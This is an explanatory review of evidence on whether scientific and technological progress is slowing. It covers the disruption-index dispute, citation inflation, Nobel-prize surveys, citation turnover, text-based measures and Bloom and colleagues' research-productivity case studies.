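The 20 percent figure is probably too high because it counts conference papers as non-research, and these are a main way of publishing results in computer science. But Park and colleagues are right that the critics should have removed the children's books. This undermines the critics' explanation of why SciSciNet has so many works without references. Their advice to leave such works out still holds, because a perfect disruptiveness score is as meaningless for a children's book such as *Captain Underpants* as it is for a paper whose references are missing.

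### The quarrel over Web of Science

The critics answer that their result does not depend on SciSciNet. In The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, Holst says that they reconstructed the original Web of Science analysis and that their critique holds there too. Funk told the magazine that the critics had reconstructed it improperly.

According to the reply, the critics described their analysis as using data that Park, Leahey and Funk had deposited publicly, but the Web of Science licence had prevented the three from depositing the identity of each paper and the regression variables. The reply also states that when Nature's editors asked, the critics acknowledged that they had added data from a third party. Their sample nonetheless contained exactly 22,479,429 papers, the same number as the original. Park and colleagues consider this extremely unlikely for a fresh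 download, because Web of Science keeps adding and removing papers. They also object that the critics published a graph of the reconstructed regression without the numbers behind it.

Outsiders can't settle this while the database is closed, but little depends on the answer. The critics' simplest test, which removed the perfect scores, used scores that Park, Leahey and Funk had deposited. The reply also reports the missing regression on the original data, which shows a fall of 0.082.

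Web of Science seems to be the better database. Park and colleagues found 48 of the critics' 100 hand-checked papers in it, and it had recorded the references correctly for 45 of them. The other three were papers that the 2023 study had excluded. Among the millions of papers that appear in both databases, 19.1 percent had recorded references only in Web of Science, and 1.2 percent only in SciSciNet. However, this comparison counts references to works that Web of Science does not contain. The disruption index cannot use those references, so a paper that cites only such works still gets a perfect score. Some of Web of Science's advantage therefore does not improve the index.

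### The test with shuffled citations

To try to rule out changes in citation habits as the cause of the decline, Park, Leahey and Funk's 2023 paper randomly rewired the real citation network. If paper A cites B and paper C cites D, the program swaps the citations so that A cites D and C cites B, as long as A and C come from the same year and so do B and D. As in the shuffling by Kim and colleagues, each paper keeps its number of references and citations.

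They rewired the network ten times. For each paper, they subtracted its average score in the rewired networks from its real score and divided the difference by the standard deviation of the ten rewired scores. The result, called a z-score, fell over time. They concluded that papers were becoming less disruptive than chance would predict, by a growing margin.

Holst and colleagues found that the average rewired score fell almost exactly as the real average did. Random citations cannot reflect a loss of originality among scientists, so the fall must come from something that rewiring leaves unchanged. The critics suggest that it comes from works without references, which still have none after rewiring and so keep their score of 1. They also found that the gap between real and rewired scores narrowed over time, so the z-score fell only because its denominator shrank.

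Park and colleagues agree that the rewired average falls but give a different reason. In a randomly rewired network, hardly any later paper cites both the focal paper and one of its references, so B almost vanishes and the score becomes F / (F + R). Rewiring barely changes R, because R depends on how often other papers cite the references, and rewiring preserves those counts. As scientists cite more, R grows and the rewired score falls, whatever happens to works without references. Park and colleagues therefore say the critics should have used a version of the index without R, (F − B) / (F + B). On this version, the real average falls while the rewired average stays flat.

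Park and colleagues are right that the critics' graph doesn't single out works without references as the cause. But their explanation also means that the original index falls when scientists simply cite more, which is another reason to distrust the raw curve. The flat line doesn't help them much either, because with B close to zero, nearly every rewired paper scores about 1 on the version without R, and the line would be flat whatever had happened. If works without references became rarer, the real average would fall while the rewired one stayed flat, which is the pattern Park and colleagues take as evidence of a real decline.

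The reply has better evidence elsewhere. When it leaves out works without references and uses the version without R, the average rank still falls by 16 percentile points in Web of Science and by nearly 10 in SciSciNet. It also reruns the critics' regression with each paper's rewired scores as an extra control, which shrinks the fall to 0.044 for papers and 0.068 for patents.

### How much of the decline survives

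The table lists the corrected declines beside the raw ones, in points on the index. The declines for papers run from 1944 or 1945 to 2010, and those for patents from 1980 to 2010.

| Calculation | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 paper, raw averages | 0.36 (physical sciences), 0.48 (social sciences) | 0.24 (computers and communications), 0.35 (drugs and medical) |
| Holst and colleagues, regression without the marker for missing references | 0.16 (SciSciNet) | 0.37 |
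| Holst and colleagues, same regression with the marker | 0.04 (SciSciNet) | 0.16 |
| Park and colleagues, regression with the marker | 0.082 (Web of Science) | 0.155 |
| Park and colleagues, also controlling for rewired scores | 0.044 (Web of Science) | 0.068 |

The critics' two regressions give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the marker. About a quarter of the fall remains for papers, and a little over two-fifths for patents. In Web of Science, the remaining 0.082 is between a sixth and a quarter of the raw falls, but this comparison is rougher because the regression also adjusts for other things, such as the average number of authors in a field.

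Both sides can therefore describe the same numbers truthfully yet seem to disagree completely. The critics say the decline has almost disappeared because they compare what remains with the original decline, while Park and colleagues say the remaining decline is large because they compare it with the differences between ordinary papers, which are tiny.

The perfect scores also have a large effect on the average. If 4.3 percent of papers score 1, they add 0.043 to the average of all papers, but the average in the reply is 0.040. If both figures describe the same collection, the remaining papers average slightly below zero.

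### Citation inflation

Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2023) argue in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* that the disruption score would fall even if the database included every reference, because scientists publish more papers than they used to and each paper cites more. The average paper had 9 references in the 1960s and 23 in the 2000s. The total number of citations made each year grows by about 5 percent, doubling every 13.6 years.

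The earlier example had ten F papers, five B papers and five R papers, for a score of 5 / 20, or 0.25. Suppose F and B stay the same, but papers that don't cite the focal paper cite its references much more often, so R rises from 5 to 85. The score falls to 5 / 100, or 0.05, and the focal paper looks far less disruptive even though scientists built on it in the same way as before.

Petersen and colleagues rewrite the formula to show the effect:

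CD = [(F − B) / (F + B)] / [1 + R / (F + B)]

Growth in the number of papers has little effect on the score by itself, because it raises F and B along with R. Longer reference lists reduce the score, because a later paper can cite the focal paper only once but can cite many more of the other works that contribute to R. R / (F + B) therefore grows roughly in proportion to the length of reference lists. For most papers R is already many times larger than F and B together, so lists that are 2.6 times as long would cut the score by about 60 percent. Counting citations for only five years does not correct this, because it reduces all three numbers in similar proportions.

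They tested the argument on simulated citation networks. The distribution of scores was stable when reference lists stayed the same length, but scores fell when the lists grew. Wu and colleagues object that the simulation was never compared with the real trend. Real papers do show the effect. Among 3 million papers from 1990 to 2009, those with 50 references scored about 0.06 lower than otherwise similar papers with 5. That difference is nearly as large as the disputed fall of 0.082, but average reference lists grew much less than tenfold, so their growth can account for only part of the fall.

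The reply's regressions adjust for the number of references, but they assume each extra reference has the same effect. The effect is probably much larger for the sixth reference than for the fiftieth, so the adjustment may miss some of the inflation.

One of the reply's other measures, the share of papers scoring above zero, avoids the problem with R because the sign of a score depends only on F and B. This share has also fallen, excluding papers with no recorded references, but the measure dropped by only 7.5 percentile points in Web of Science and about 4 in SciSciNet, less than any of the others. Even this drop could partly reflect longer reference lists, since a later paper with more references is more likely to share one with the focal paper, which moves it from F to B. Petersen and colleagues add that scientists now cite themselves more, and authors who cite their own earlier papers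 often cite those papers' sources again.

In *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) tried to measure the trend without these biases, using 7.8 million papers published between 1995 and 2015. After adjusting for the length of reference lists, they found a total change in the index of only 0.00045, with a slight rise after 2005.

Wu and colleagues, who include Park, Leahey and Funk, object that the study by Petersen and colleagues begins after the steepest part of the decline and leaves out papers with fewer than 10 references or more than 1,000 citations. Those exclusions may have removed some of the most disruptive work. The objection about dates is a good one, because nearly four-fifths of the fall of 0.082 in the reply's regression came before 1995. But the regression also shows a fall of about 0.018 between 1995 and 2010, roughly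 forty times the change that Petersen and colleagues found, so the dates can't explain the whole difference. Some of it must come from the exclusions, the database or the adjustments.

The same method would also be hard to extend back to 1945, because papers in the 1960s averaged 9 references and most would fail the requirement of at least 10. The best evidence against inflation as a full explanation is Yu and co-authors' 2025 study of 114 million papers. According to Wu and colleagues, that study checked for both inflation and works without references and still found a decline.

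### Patents and the 1976 cut-off

In the 2023 paper, the researchers chose to ignore all references to patents granted before 1976, when electronic records of American patents begin. This choice left the most important gap in the patent data. Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2026), in *Is There a Secular Decline in Disruptive Patents?*, accept the disruption index as a measure but show how the gap affected it. In the 2023 data, a patent from 1980 could have references only to patents from the previous few years, while one from 2010 could have references spanning more than three decades. One patent granted in 1980 cites 13 earlier patents, all from 1958 to 1974, so it has no references in that data.

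Macher and colleagues restored the references that the cut-off had excluded and recalculated the scores of 3.66 million patents. Under the 2023 method, the average score fell from 0.39 in 1980 to 0.05 in 2010. With all references included, it fell from 0.09 to 0.05, so the cut-off accounts for 88 percent of the decline. When they moved the cut-off to 1986 and then to 1996, a new steep decline appeared just after each new date. The timing of a real change in invention would probably not depend on which cut-off the researchers chose.

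This also explains the critics' finding that 98 of 100 patents recorded as having no references did have some. Park and colleagues checked the same patents and found only one missing reference that should have been included under their rules. They had deliberately excluded references to foreign patents, patent applications and scientific papers. So the database contained few errors, but the rules had removed references that the index needs.

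The marker for missing references does not fix this. A patent that cites six patents from the 1960s and one from 1978 keeps only the 1978 reference, so the regression treats its references as complete. Later patents that cite both it and one of the six older patents still count as F when they should count as B. That is probably the main reason the fall of 0.155 in the reply is so much larger than the 0.04 that Macher and colleagues found.

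A fall from 0.09 to 0.05 is still a drop of more than 40%, and Wu and colleagues count the study among those that found a decline. But Macher and colleagues also found that the number of highly disruptive patents has grown since 1980, especially since 2008, whereas the 2023 paper found that it was stable. Part of the difference comes from a 1999 law that required the United States to publish most patent applications before granting the patents. Inventors began citing applications as well as patents, and the 2023 paper did not count the citations to applications.

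### What both sides accept

Park and colleagues acknowledge the plotting fault but point out that it affected two panels of one supplementary figure and none of their calculations. They have not conceded that works without references distorted the result, but their own regression shows a much smaller fall than the averages they published in 2023. The critics' regressions still show scores falling once the marker is included, and Ginis says the correction does not mean "science is actually becoming more groundbreaking".

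Both sides' calculations show that the score did decline, but much less than the original graphs suggested. The two sides disagree about whether this reflects a change in science. Funk says the only interesting question now is why disruptiveness is declining, while the VUB statement says there is no convincing evidence that research is less groundbreaking than it used to be. Some researchers have already stopped scoring works without references. *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones* (2026), for example, calculates the index only for papers that have both references and citations.

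## Prizes, expert rankings and text as measures of scientific progress

The dispute over missing references affects only measures that depend on reference lists. Other researchers have asked scientists which discoveries matter most, tracked which papers stay at the top of a field, or compared the wording of papers and patents. Not all of these measures show a decline, and those that do show it at different times.

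### Scientists' rankings of Nobel discoveries

Patrick Collison, a founder of the payments company Stripe, and the physicist Michael Nielsen ran the best-known survey and described it in The Atlantic in 2018. According to the extract in Slashdot's *Science is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck*, they asked scientists which of two Nobel-winning discoveries in their own field had contributed more to scientific understanding. A physicist might compare the discovery of the neutron with that of the cosmic microwave background, the afterglow of the Big Bang. For physics, 93 researchers from leading departments judged 1,370 pairs, or about 15 each. As Nanopolitan (2018) notes, each discovery counted towards the decade in which it was made, even if the prize came later. A decade's score is the chance that one of its discoveries would beat a discovery from another decade.

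Physicists rated discoveries from the 1910s through the 1930s highest, when quantum mechanics took shape. They rated the first decade of the century poorly, partly because its prizewinning work included a better way of lighting lighthouses and buoys. UnHerd (2018) describes another strong period in the 1960s, followed by a decline. In chemistry and medicine, by contrast, discoveries from the second half of the century were rated higher than those from the first, with no obvious trend within the second half, according to New Things Under the Sun's *Science is getting harder*.

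The results stop at the end of the 1980s. Collison and Nielsen wrote that only three physics discoveries made since 1990 had won a Nobel Prize, too few to judge the 1990s, and they took that shortage as a bad sign. Their count seems too low, because by 2018 the prize had gone to five such discoveries: Bose–Einstein condensates (1995), the accelerating expansion of the universe (1998), neutrino oscillations (1998), graphene (2004) and the detection of gravitational waves (2015). Five is still a small number for 28 years of prizes.

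The survey therefore gives some evidence of a decline in physics but none in chemistry or medicine. Collison and Nielsen's broader claim is that research has become less productive. The number of American science PhDs, the number of publications and research funding had all grown greatly since the 1960s, but even the fields that held steady had not improved to match.

### What Nobel Prizes leave out

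Hindsight is an obvious problem, because physicists in 2018 knew the consequences of discovering the neutron, including nuclear power, but had seen fewer of the consequences of discoveries made in the 1980s. If hindsight explained everything, though, chemists and medical researchers should also have preferred the early twentieth century, and they didn't.

The prizes also cover science very unevenly. Lab Manager's *Nobel Prize-Winning Work Is Concentrated in Minority of Scientific Fields* reports that, of 114 fields analyzed, five (particle physics, atomic physics, cell biology, neuroscience and molecular chemistry) took more than half of the prizes with about 10 percent of the papers. Newer awards have only partly filled the gaps. Gaule (2026), in *The “Missing Nobels”*, ranked the 99 most prestigious international science prizes and found that computer science, engineering, psychology and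 the social sciences still receive little recognition for their size. If talented people moved from physics into computing after 1970, a survey of physics prizes would show the decline in physics but miss the progress they made in computing.

No more than three people can share a Nobel Prize, a limit that Physics Today's *In praise of prizes* (2018) calls arbitrary when large teams do so much of modern science. Ernest Rutherford was the sole author of the 1911 paper announcing the atomic nucleus, while the two papers announcing the Higgs particle in 2012 had nearly 3,000 authors each. The committee may pass over a discovery made by so many people, or honour the theorists who predicted it, which dates the achievement to decades before the discovery.

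Each field also gets only one prize a year, however much science grows, so the survey compares the best few discoveries of each decade and cannot detect an increase in the number of discoveries. New Things Under the Sun uses this to argue that science has slowed, because the best of a large pool should beat the best of a small one. If the importance of discoveries followed a bell curve, the best of 10 would on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 about 2.5. So if the pool grew tenfold and the winners got no better, the typical candidate must have got worse. This is a good argument if the committee picks the best from the whole pool, but the committee's neglect of most fields suggests that it doesn't.

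### Why the prizes come later

Nobel Prizes used to follow discoveries much more quickly. New Things Under the Sun calculates that before the 1970s, about 90 percent of the papers behind each year's awards were less than twenty years old. By 2015 the ten-year average had fallen to close to 50 percent. Scientific American's *Does Growing Time Lag for Nobels Portend End of Fundamental Discoveries* reports that Santo Fortunato, lead author of a letter to Nature on the same trend, told a journalist that science was "running out of fundamental discoveries".

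But the delay would also grow if science were making more prize-worthy discoveries than before. Suppose a field makes two such discoveries a year and the committee honours one a year, oldest first. After 40 years, its 40 prizes have covered only the discoveries of the first 20 years, so the wait has grown to 20 years even though the field has never slowed down.

New Things Under the Sun questions whether the committee works through a backlog like this. The committee honoured Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier in 2020, less than a decade after their main work on the gene-editing tool CRISPR. This shows that it will recognise exceptional work quickly, but it could still have a backlog of other discoveries. A stronger argument against a backlog is that respondents to Collison and Nielsen's survey did not rate discoveries from the 1980s especially highly, although that decade produced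 many more papers than earlier ones.

The committee also has good reason to wait until findings have been checked. A 2014 National Geographic article took the growing delay as a sign of decline, but mentioned a possible counterexample: new evidence that the universe expanded faster than light just after the Big Bang. Within a year, further analysis showed that dust in our galaxy could account for the evidence.

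### Turnover among the most-cited papers

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, studied how easily new papers join a field's most-cited work. They used 90 million papers published from 1960 to 2014, sorted into 241 subjects. For each subject and year, they ranked the 50 most-cited papers and calculated the rank correlation between that order and the next year's. The correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

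The predicted correlation is 0.25 in a subject that publishes 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in one that publishes 100,000. Citations also become more concentrated as a subject grows. When electrical and electronic engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1 percent of papers received 8.6 percent of the citations and the least-cited half received 43.7 percent. At 100,000 papers a year, those shares were 16.7 percent and a little over 20 percent.

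Part of the increase in stability is probably just statistics. If one paper averages 12 citations a year and another averages 10, chance will reverse their order in about three years out of ten. If the averages are 1,200 and 1,000, it almost never will. As a field grows, it produces more citations, so its rankings would become steadier even if readers behaved as before. But this doesn't explain all of the increase, because in the largest fields the most-cited papers receive as many citations each year as the year before, while papers just outside the top 1 percent receive about 17 percent fewer each year.

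Chu and Evans propose two ways in which crowding could hold back a good idea after it is published. First, readers and reviewers with too much to read may judge each new paper by its relation to famous ones, which gives authors a reason to present their work as an extension of something familiar and to avoid ideas that don't fit. Second, new ideas may interfere with each other's spread. Chu and Evans compare a field to a sandpile. When grains fall a few at a time, one can occasionally set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but when many fall at once, they cause small slides that interrupt each other. Similarly, newer papers may now draw attention away from a paper before it becomes known, where once it would have gained readers gradually as scientists found it in each other's references.

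The time that successful papers take to rise fits this account. In a large field, a paper that does not succeed at once rarely succeeds later. Chu and Evans estimate that papers published in 1980 that reached the top 0.1 percent of their field took a median of nine years to get there if the field published 1,000 papers a year, and less than one year if it published 100,000.

Large fields also tend to be old, and a mature field might settle on a stable set of classics whatever its size. In the *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans concede that they cannot rule this out directly. When they adjust for the year and for fixed differences between subjects, a tenfold increase in field size is associated with a correlation only 0.09 higher, about the same increase as with 15 years of ageing. The unadjusted figures imply an increase of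 roughly 0.25, so the adjustments remove nearly two-thirds of the apparent effect of size.

A stable ranking doesn't prove that a field has stopped progressing either. The same paper has been the most cited in molecular biology every year since 1982. It describes a way to measure how much protein is in a sample, and biologists kept using the method while their field changed. If Chu and Evans are right about crowding, though, AI that helps scientists write more papers could slow the adoption of new ideas, unless it also helps them read more.

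### The range of concepts in titles

*Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science* (Milojević, 2015) counts the different concepts in the titles of about 20 million papers, rather than using prizes or citations. Software splits the titles into phrases of up to three words and drops general words such as "study" and "method". It then takes 10,000 phrases at a time, from roughly 3,000 papers, and counts how many are distinct. Every sample contains the same number of phrases, so the growth of the literature does not distort the count, though it can distort the share of unique words in titles.

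The range of all three fields that Milojević studied grew only a few-fold, while the number of papers grew a hundredfold or more. Changes in range often did not follow changes in the number of papers. During the Second World War, the number of physics papers fell to about a fifth of its earlier level, but the field's range did not shrink. Physics expanded fastest in the 1970s, when the number of papers was flat. Since the mid-1980s its range has grown more slowly than at any time in the previous fifty years. Astronomy has kept expanding at much the same pace since the late 1950s, and biomedicine expanded fastest in the 1960s.

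A later update covers science as a whole. According to New Things Under the Sun, Milojević found in 2022 that the range grew for most of the twentieth century, gradually stopped growing at some point after the 1970s, and has since fallen slightly. This is more worrying than the result for the three separate fields. As further support, New Things Under the Sun cites a study in which the number of different keywords grew more slowly than the number of papers from 1999 to 2013, but this adds little because the study did not compare equal amounts of text.

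The title counts and the Nobel survey differ on when physics did best. The physicists surveyed chose the 1910s through the 1930s, but Milojević finds little change in the early decades of the century. Her physics data come only from American journals, and most of the founders of quantum mechanics worked in Europe. Even with complete data the two measures could differ, because a few deep ideas can transform a subject without adding many phrases to its titles, while work on new materials and particles can add many phrases without changing anyone's view of nature.

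### The wording of patents

Two groups of economists have used the full text of American patents in a similar way. One group, Bowen and co-authors, looks at whether a patent uses words that are spreading quickly through other patents at the time, which suggests that the technology is changing fast. Wu and colleagues report in their inventory of studies that, by this measure, the average disruptive potential of American patents had fallen to roughly a quarter of its peak by 2010.

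Bryan Kelly, Dimitris Papanikolaou and co-authors (2021), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, compare the text of each patent with that of earlier and later patents. An important patent should be unlike earlier patents but like later ones, because later inventors took up its ideas. They divide each patent's similarity to later patents by its similarity to earlier ones, and call the patents with the highest scores breakthroughs. Their index of breakthroughs, which goes back to 1840, moves in waves. Electricity and transport drove it in the 1880s, chemicals and electricity in the 1920s and 1930s, and computers and communications after 1980.

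One measure shows a collapse by 2010, while the other shows a new wave of breakthroughs in the preceding decades, but both may be right. Bowen and co-authors average over all patents, so many minor ones can lower their figure, while Kelly and co-authors look only at the top of the distribution. The two measures also score patents differently, since a minor patent in a booming field may use fast-spreading words that it did nothing to introduce.

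Comparisons with a peak also need some care, because a series that moves in waves is below its peak most of the time. This applies to the statement in Works in Progress that breakthrough patents are "well below their peak".

### Foundational work

Hongbo Fang and James Evans (the co-author of the study of large fields) return to citations but ask a different question from the disruption index. In *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science*, they classify each citation of a paper by what else the citing paper refers to:

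- The citation is foundational if the citing paper refers to more of the later work that cites the focal paper than of the focal paper's own references.
- It is extensional if the focal paper's references outnumber that later work.
- It is generalising if the citing paper refers to neither.

Their examples come from "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models. It discusses an older type of neural network together with many of its successors, so the older paper on that network served as a foundation. The 2017 paper also uses a technique called layer normalisation, which it cites by itself, as a tool.

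The foundation index is the share of a paper's citations that are foundational. Its average fell from 0.059 in 1950 to 0.025 in 1990, then only slightly, to 0.022, by 2024. The share of generalising citations fell from 40.5 percent in 1950 to 21.4 percent in 1990, then recovered to 38.2 percent by 2024. Fang and Evans conclude that innovation has moved from within fields to between them, as scientists produce more software, datasets, reviews and other work that people in other fields can use. Wu and colleagues, however, list the same study as evidence of decline.

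The numbers fit either description, because Fang and Evans accept that generalising work is not the main source of breakthroughs. By their own measure, a smaller share of science now lays foundations, and it is unclear how much the extra tools make up for this. The study casts more doubt on the disruption index. About 74 percent of the citations that the index counts as disruptive are generalising, so many papers may have scored well because people in other fields found them useful, not because they replaced earlier work. The foundation index is also better than the disruption index at identifying Nobel-winning papers.

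Gaps in the databases affect this result too. If Fang and Evans include papers with no recorded references, the recovery in generalising work begins around 2010 instead of 1990, which weakens their suggestion that the internet helped cause it.

### Late recognition and relative judgement

Like the Nobel committee, Kelly and co-authors have to wait, because nobody can tell how closely later inventors will follow a new patent until they have had time to do so. Chu and Evans reduce this problem by testing a paper's chance of reaching the top 0.1 percent only for papers published by 2000, which had at least 14 years to be noticed. This makes the comparison fairer but leaves out the most recent science. Milojević's counts can be made immediately, because the phrases in a title don't change after publication.

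Rankings can show that recent work compares badly with older work, but they cannot show how much science achieves in a year. More time would not remove this limit. In Collison and Nielsen's survey, one decade can win more often only if another wins less often. If every discovery since 1900 had been twice as important, the results would have been the same. Likewise, only 50 papers can be in a field's top 50, however good newer papers are.

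The comparison may also favour whoever came first. Holden Karnofsky argues in *How artistic ideas could get harder to find* that audiences judge art partly by its originality, so every admired work makes the next one harder to create. Someone who wrote a symphony in Beethoven's style today would get little credit, even if it were just as good. He contrasts this with software, where sequels usually improve on the original because users care about usefulness. Science is somewhere in between. A physicist who refines an existing theory gets credit only for the refinement, although the refined theory explains more than the original. A new chip or wheat variety is closer to software, because researchers can measure its density or yield without judging its originality.

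## Research effort against results in chips, crops, medicines and the whole economy

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares research effort with results in computer chips, crops, medicine, individual companies and the American economy, using measures such as chip density and crop yields. In almost every case, research effort had grown many times over, while results had improved at about the same rate as before or more slowly. The paper, published in the American Economic Review, became the standard evidence that a given amount of research yields less than it used to.

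### From research spending to research productivity

In the working paper that preceded the article, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) start from an equation:

growth rate = research productivity × effective researchers

The number of effective researchers is research spending divided by the average income of American men with at least four years of college. If that average is $100,000 a year, a laboratory with a budget of $10 million has 100 effective researchers, however it splits the money between salaries and equipment. Dividing by consumer prices instead would be misleading, because wages rise faster than prices as a country gets richer. A laboratory that employed the same 100 people for fifty years would seem to be making more and more effort.

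Dividing by wages should also allow for differences in talent. If an industry has to hire weaker researchers as it expands, it can pay them less, and they add less to the total.

Bloom and colleagues wanted to test a common assumption in economics, that research productivity is constant. In Paul Romer's 1990 model, which makes this assumption, a fixed number of researchers can keep an economy growing at 2 percent a year forever, and twice as many can make it grow at 4 percent. Jason Crawford recounts in *Draft for comment*, an essay on the history of this debate, that Charles Jones (one of Bloom's co-authors) objected in 1995 that growth had not accelerated in this way. The number of American scientists and engineers doing research had risen from under 200,000 in 1950 to nearly 1 million in 1987.

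Defenders of the assumption replied that the number of products might be growing as fast as the number of researchers. If ten times as many researchers work on ten times as many products, each product has as many researchers as before and may improve at the same rate. Economy-wide figures can't rule this out, so Bloom and colleagues looked at individual products.

### Chips

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows 35 percent a year compounded continuously. Bloom and colleagues treat that rate as constant from 1971 to 2014. Over the same period, the research effort of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip equipment rose about 18-fold. The same growth therefore took about 18 times the effort, so research productivity in 2014 was about one-eighteenth of its 1971 level. That is a fall of about 6.8 percent a year, or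 a halving roughly every ten years.

The size of the fall depends on which research is counted. Semiconductors accounted for 75 percent of Intel's patents in 1970 but only 8 percent in 2010, so much of Intel's later research may have had nothing to do with Moore's Law. When Bloom and colleagues weighted each firm's spending by its share of semiconductor patents, the fall shrank to 8-fold. A broader count gave a 26-fold fall. Counting only Intel gives a 347-fold fall, but Intel did only 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects the company's growth.

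The table gives the main results from the working paper.

| Case | Period | Rise in research effort | Change in research productivity | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold fall | -6.8% |
| Corn, seed research | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold fall | -9.9% |
| Soybeans, seed research | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold fall | -7.3% |
| Wheat, seed research | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold fall | -6.1% |
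| Cotton, seed research | 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 4-fold fall | -3.4% |
| Cotton, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | 1.7-fold rise | +1.3% |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | 9-fold | 5-fold fall | -3.5% |
| Cancer, clinical trials | 1975–2006 | 14-fold | 5-fold fall | -5.1% |
| Heart disease, clinical trials | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold fall | -7.2% |
| Companies, by sales | Three decades from 1980 on | 4-fold | 9-fold fall | -11.1% |
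| American economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold fall | -5.1% |

Bloom and colleagues chose products for which they could find figures on both results and research. They considered gene sequencing, whose price has fallen sharply, but left it out partly because cheaper computers had contributed to the fall. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues reply in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2021) that computers have helped every field, including chip-making. Leaving out a field with unusually fast progress may make the average decline in research productivity look steeper than it was.

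### Crops

American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing by about 1.5 percent a year. From 1969 to 2009, research effort on better seeds grew between 6-fold and 23-fold, depending on the crop. When research on herbicides and pesticides is included, effort grew much less, and research productivity for cotton rose. So the abstract's claim that ideas are getting harder to find "everywhere we look" is slightly too strong.

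Guzey and colleagues point out that weeds and pests evolve resistance. If a herbicide stops working after ten years and researchers invent a replacement every ten years, they do useful work at a steady rate without raising yields. This is a good reason not to treat yields as a count of ideas. But resistance could explain the falling trend only if it took up a growing share of the research. Even then, farmers would be getting less extra yield for each research dollar, which is what matters for growth.

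### New drugs

In 2012, Jack Scannell and co-authors described a long fall in the number of new drugs per research dollar. Crawford cites one difficulty they called the "better than the Beatles" problem. A new drug has to improve on those doctors already prescribe, as if nobody would buy a new song unless it was better than the Beatles.

Bloom and colleagues measured the same decline by comparing the number of new drugs that the Food and Drug Administration approved each year with the research effort of American pharmaceutical companies. Approvals showed little trend for most of the period after 1970, while effort eventually rose 9-fold. By 2007, research productivity had fallen 11-fold. It then more than doubled by 2014, reaching a fifth of its 1970 level. The years 2014 and 2015 had some of the highest numbers of approvals on record. Productivity can therefore partly recover after decades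 of decline, though a few good years are not enough to establish that the long decline has ended.

A count of drugs gives a cure for a deadly disease the same weight as a minor improvement. The spending figures omit research that foreign companies do outside the United States, although the approvals include those companies' drugs. The cost of a new drug also depends on both the trials regulators require and how hard the drug was to discover.

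### Deaths from cancer and heart disease

To judge the results of medical research, Bloom and colleagues also estimated the years of life saved by progress against particular diseases. For each disease, they multiplied its share of all deaths by the years of life lost per death and by the percentage fall in its death rate. Suppose cancer causes a fifth of all deaths, each cancer death takes away ten years of life, and the death rate falls by 5 percent. The gain is 0.2 × 10 × 0.05 = 0.1 years per person, or 100 years per 1,000 people. Their actual estimate for cancer peaked at just over 100 years per 1,000 people around 1990, then fell to about 60 in the 2000s.

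"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses the number of publications to measure research effort on each disease, because data on spending are scarce. Each published cancer trial corresponded to more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but only just over one year in 2006. Research productivity had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, however. From 1975 to 2006 it fell 4.8-fold if only clinical trials are counted, and 1.2-fold if all publications are. Publications are a poor measure of effort, because scientists can split the same work into more papers.

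Guzey and colleagues found that Bloom and colleagues measured death rates inconsistently. For heart disease, Bloom and colleagues used deaths among everyone aged 55 to 64, which credits research that prevents illness, but for cancer they used deaths among people already diagnosed, which does not. Survival after diagnosis also improves when doctors find tumours earlier, even if patients die at the same age as before. Wider screening could account for some of the gains around 1990 and some of the later decline. These problems make the mortality figures the weakest evidence among the case studies.

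### Companies

Chips, crops and medicines may not be typical, so Bloom and colleagues also looked at publicly traded American companies. They compared each firm's research spending with the growth of its sales, stock-market value, employment or sales per worker. Among 469 firms that they could follow for three decades, research productivity, measured by sales growth, fell about 9-fold. Research productivity rose at between 12 and 22 percent of firms, depending on the sample.

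They left out decades in which a firm's sales shrank, reasoning that innovation doesn't make a company smaller. This seems to have biased the result little, since the fall was still about 8-fold when they kept those firms and set any growth below 1 percent to 1 percent. The life cycle of companies is a bigger problem. Successful young firms grow fast and then slow down as their markets fill up, which would make research productivity fall even if ideas were no harder to find.

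### The whole economy

Particular technologies may always run out of room for improvement while new ones take their place. An economist studying mechanical calculators or vacuum tubes would have found diminishing returns but missed the transistor. Guzey and colleagues argue that the case studies therefore can't show whether ideas in general are getting harder to find. Bloom and colleagues accept that new technologies could make up for declines in old ones, and look for the answer in the whole economy, where growth from new kinds of product should also appear.

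For the whole economy, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures results by growth in total factor productivity (TFP), and effort by investment in "intellectual property products" from the national accounts. This investment is mostly research and development but also includes software, music, books and films. TFP growth fell from 1.82 percent a year in the 1930s to 1.01 percent between 2000 and 2014, while effort rose 23-fold. Research productivity, which is TFP growth divided by effort, therefore fell by a factor of 23 × 1.82 / 1.01, or about 41. At that rate, it halves every 13 years.

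Research productivity fell 8-fold between the 1960s and the 2000s, but only 1.7-fold after the 1980s. The decline since the 1980s has been roughly half as fast as the average since the 1930s, so the often-quoted statement that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years describes the long-run average better than the recent past. Americans also use ideas from abroad, which the measure of effort leaves out. According to the blog Nintil, a 2020 follow-up by the economists Boeing and Hünermund applied the same method outside the United States and also found falling research productivity.

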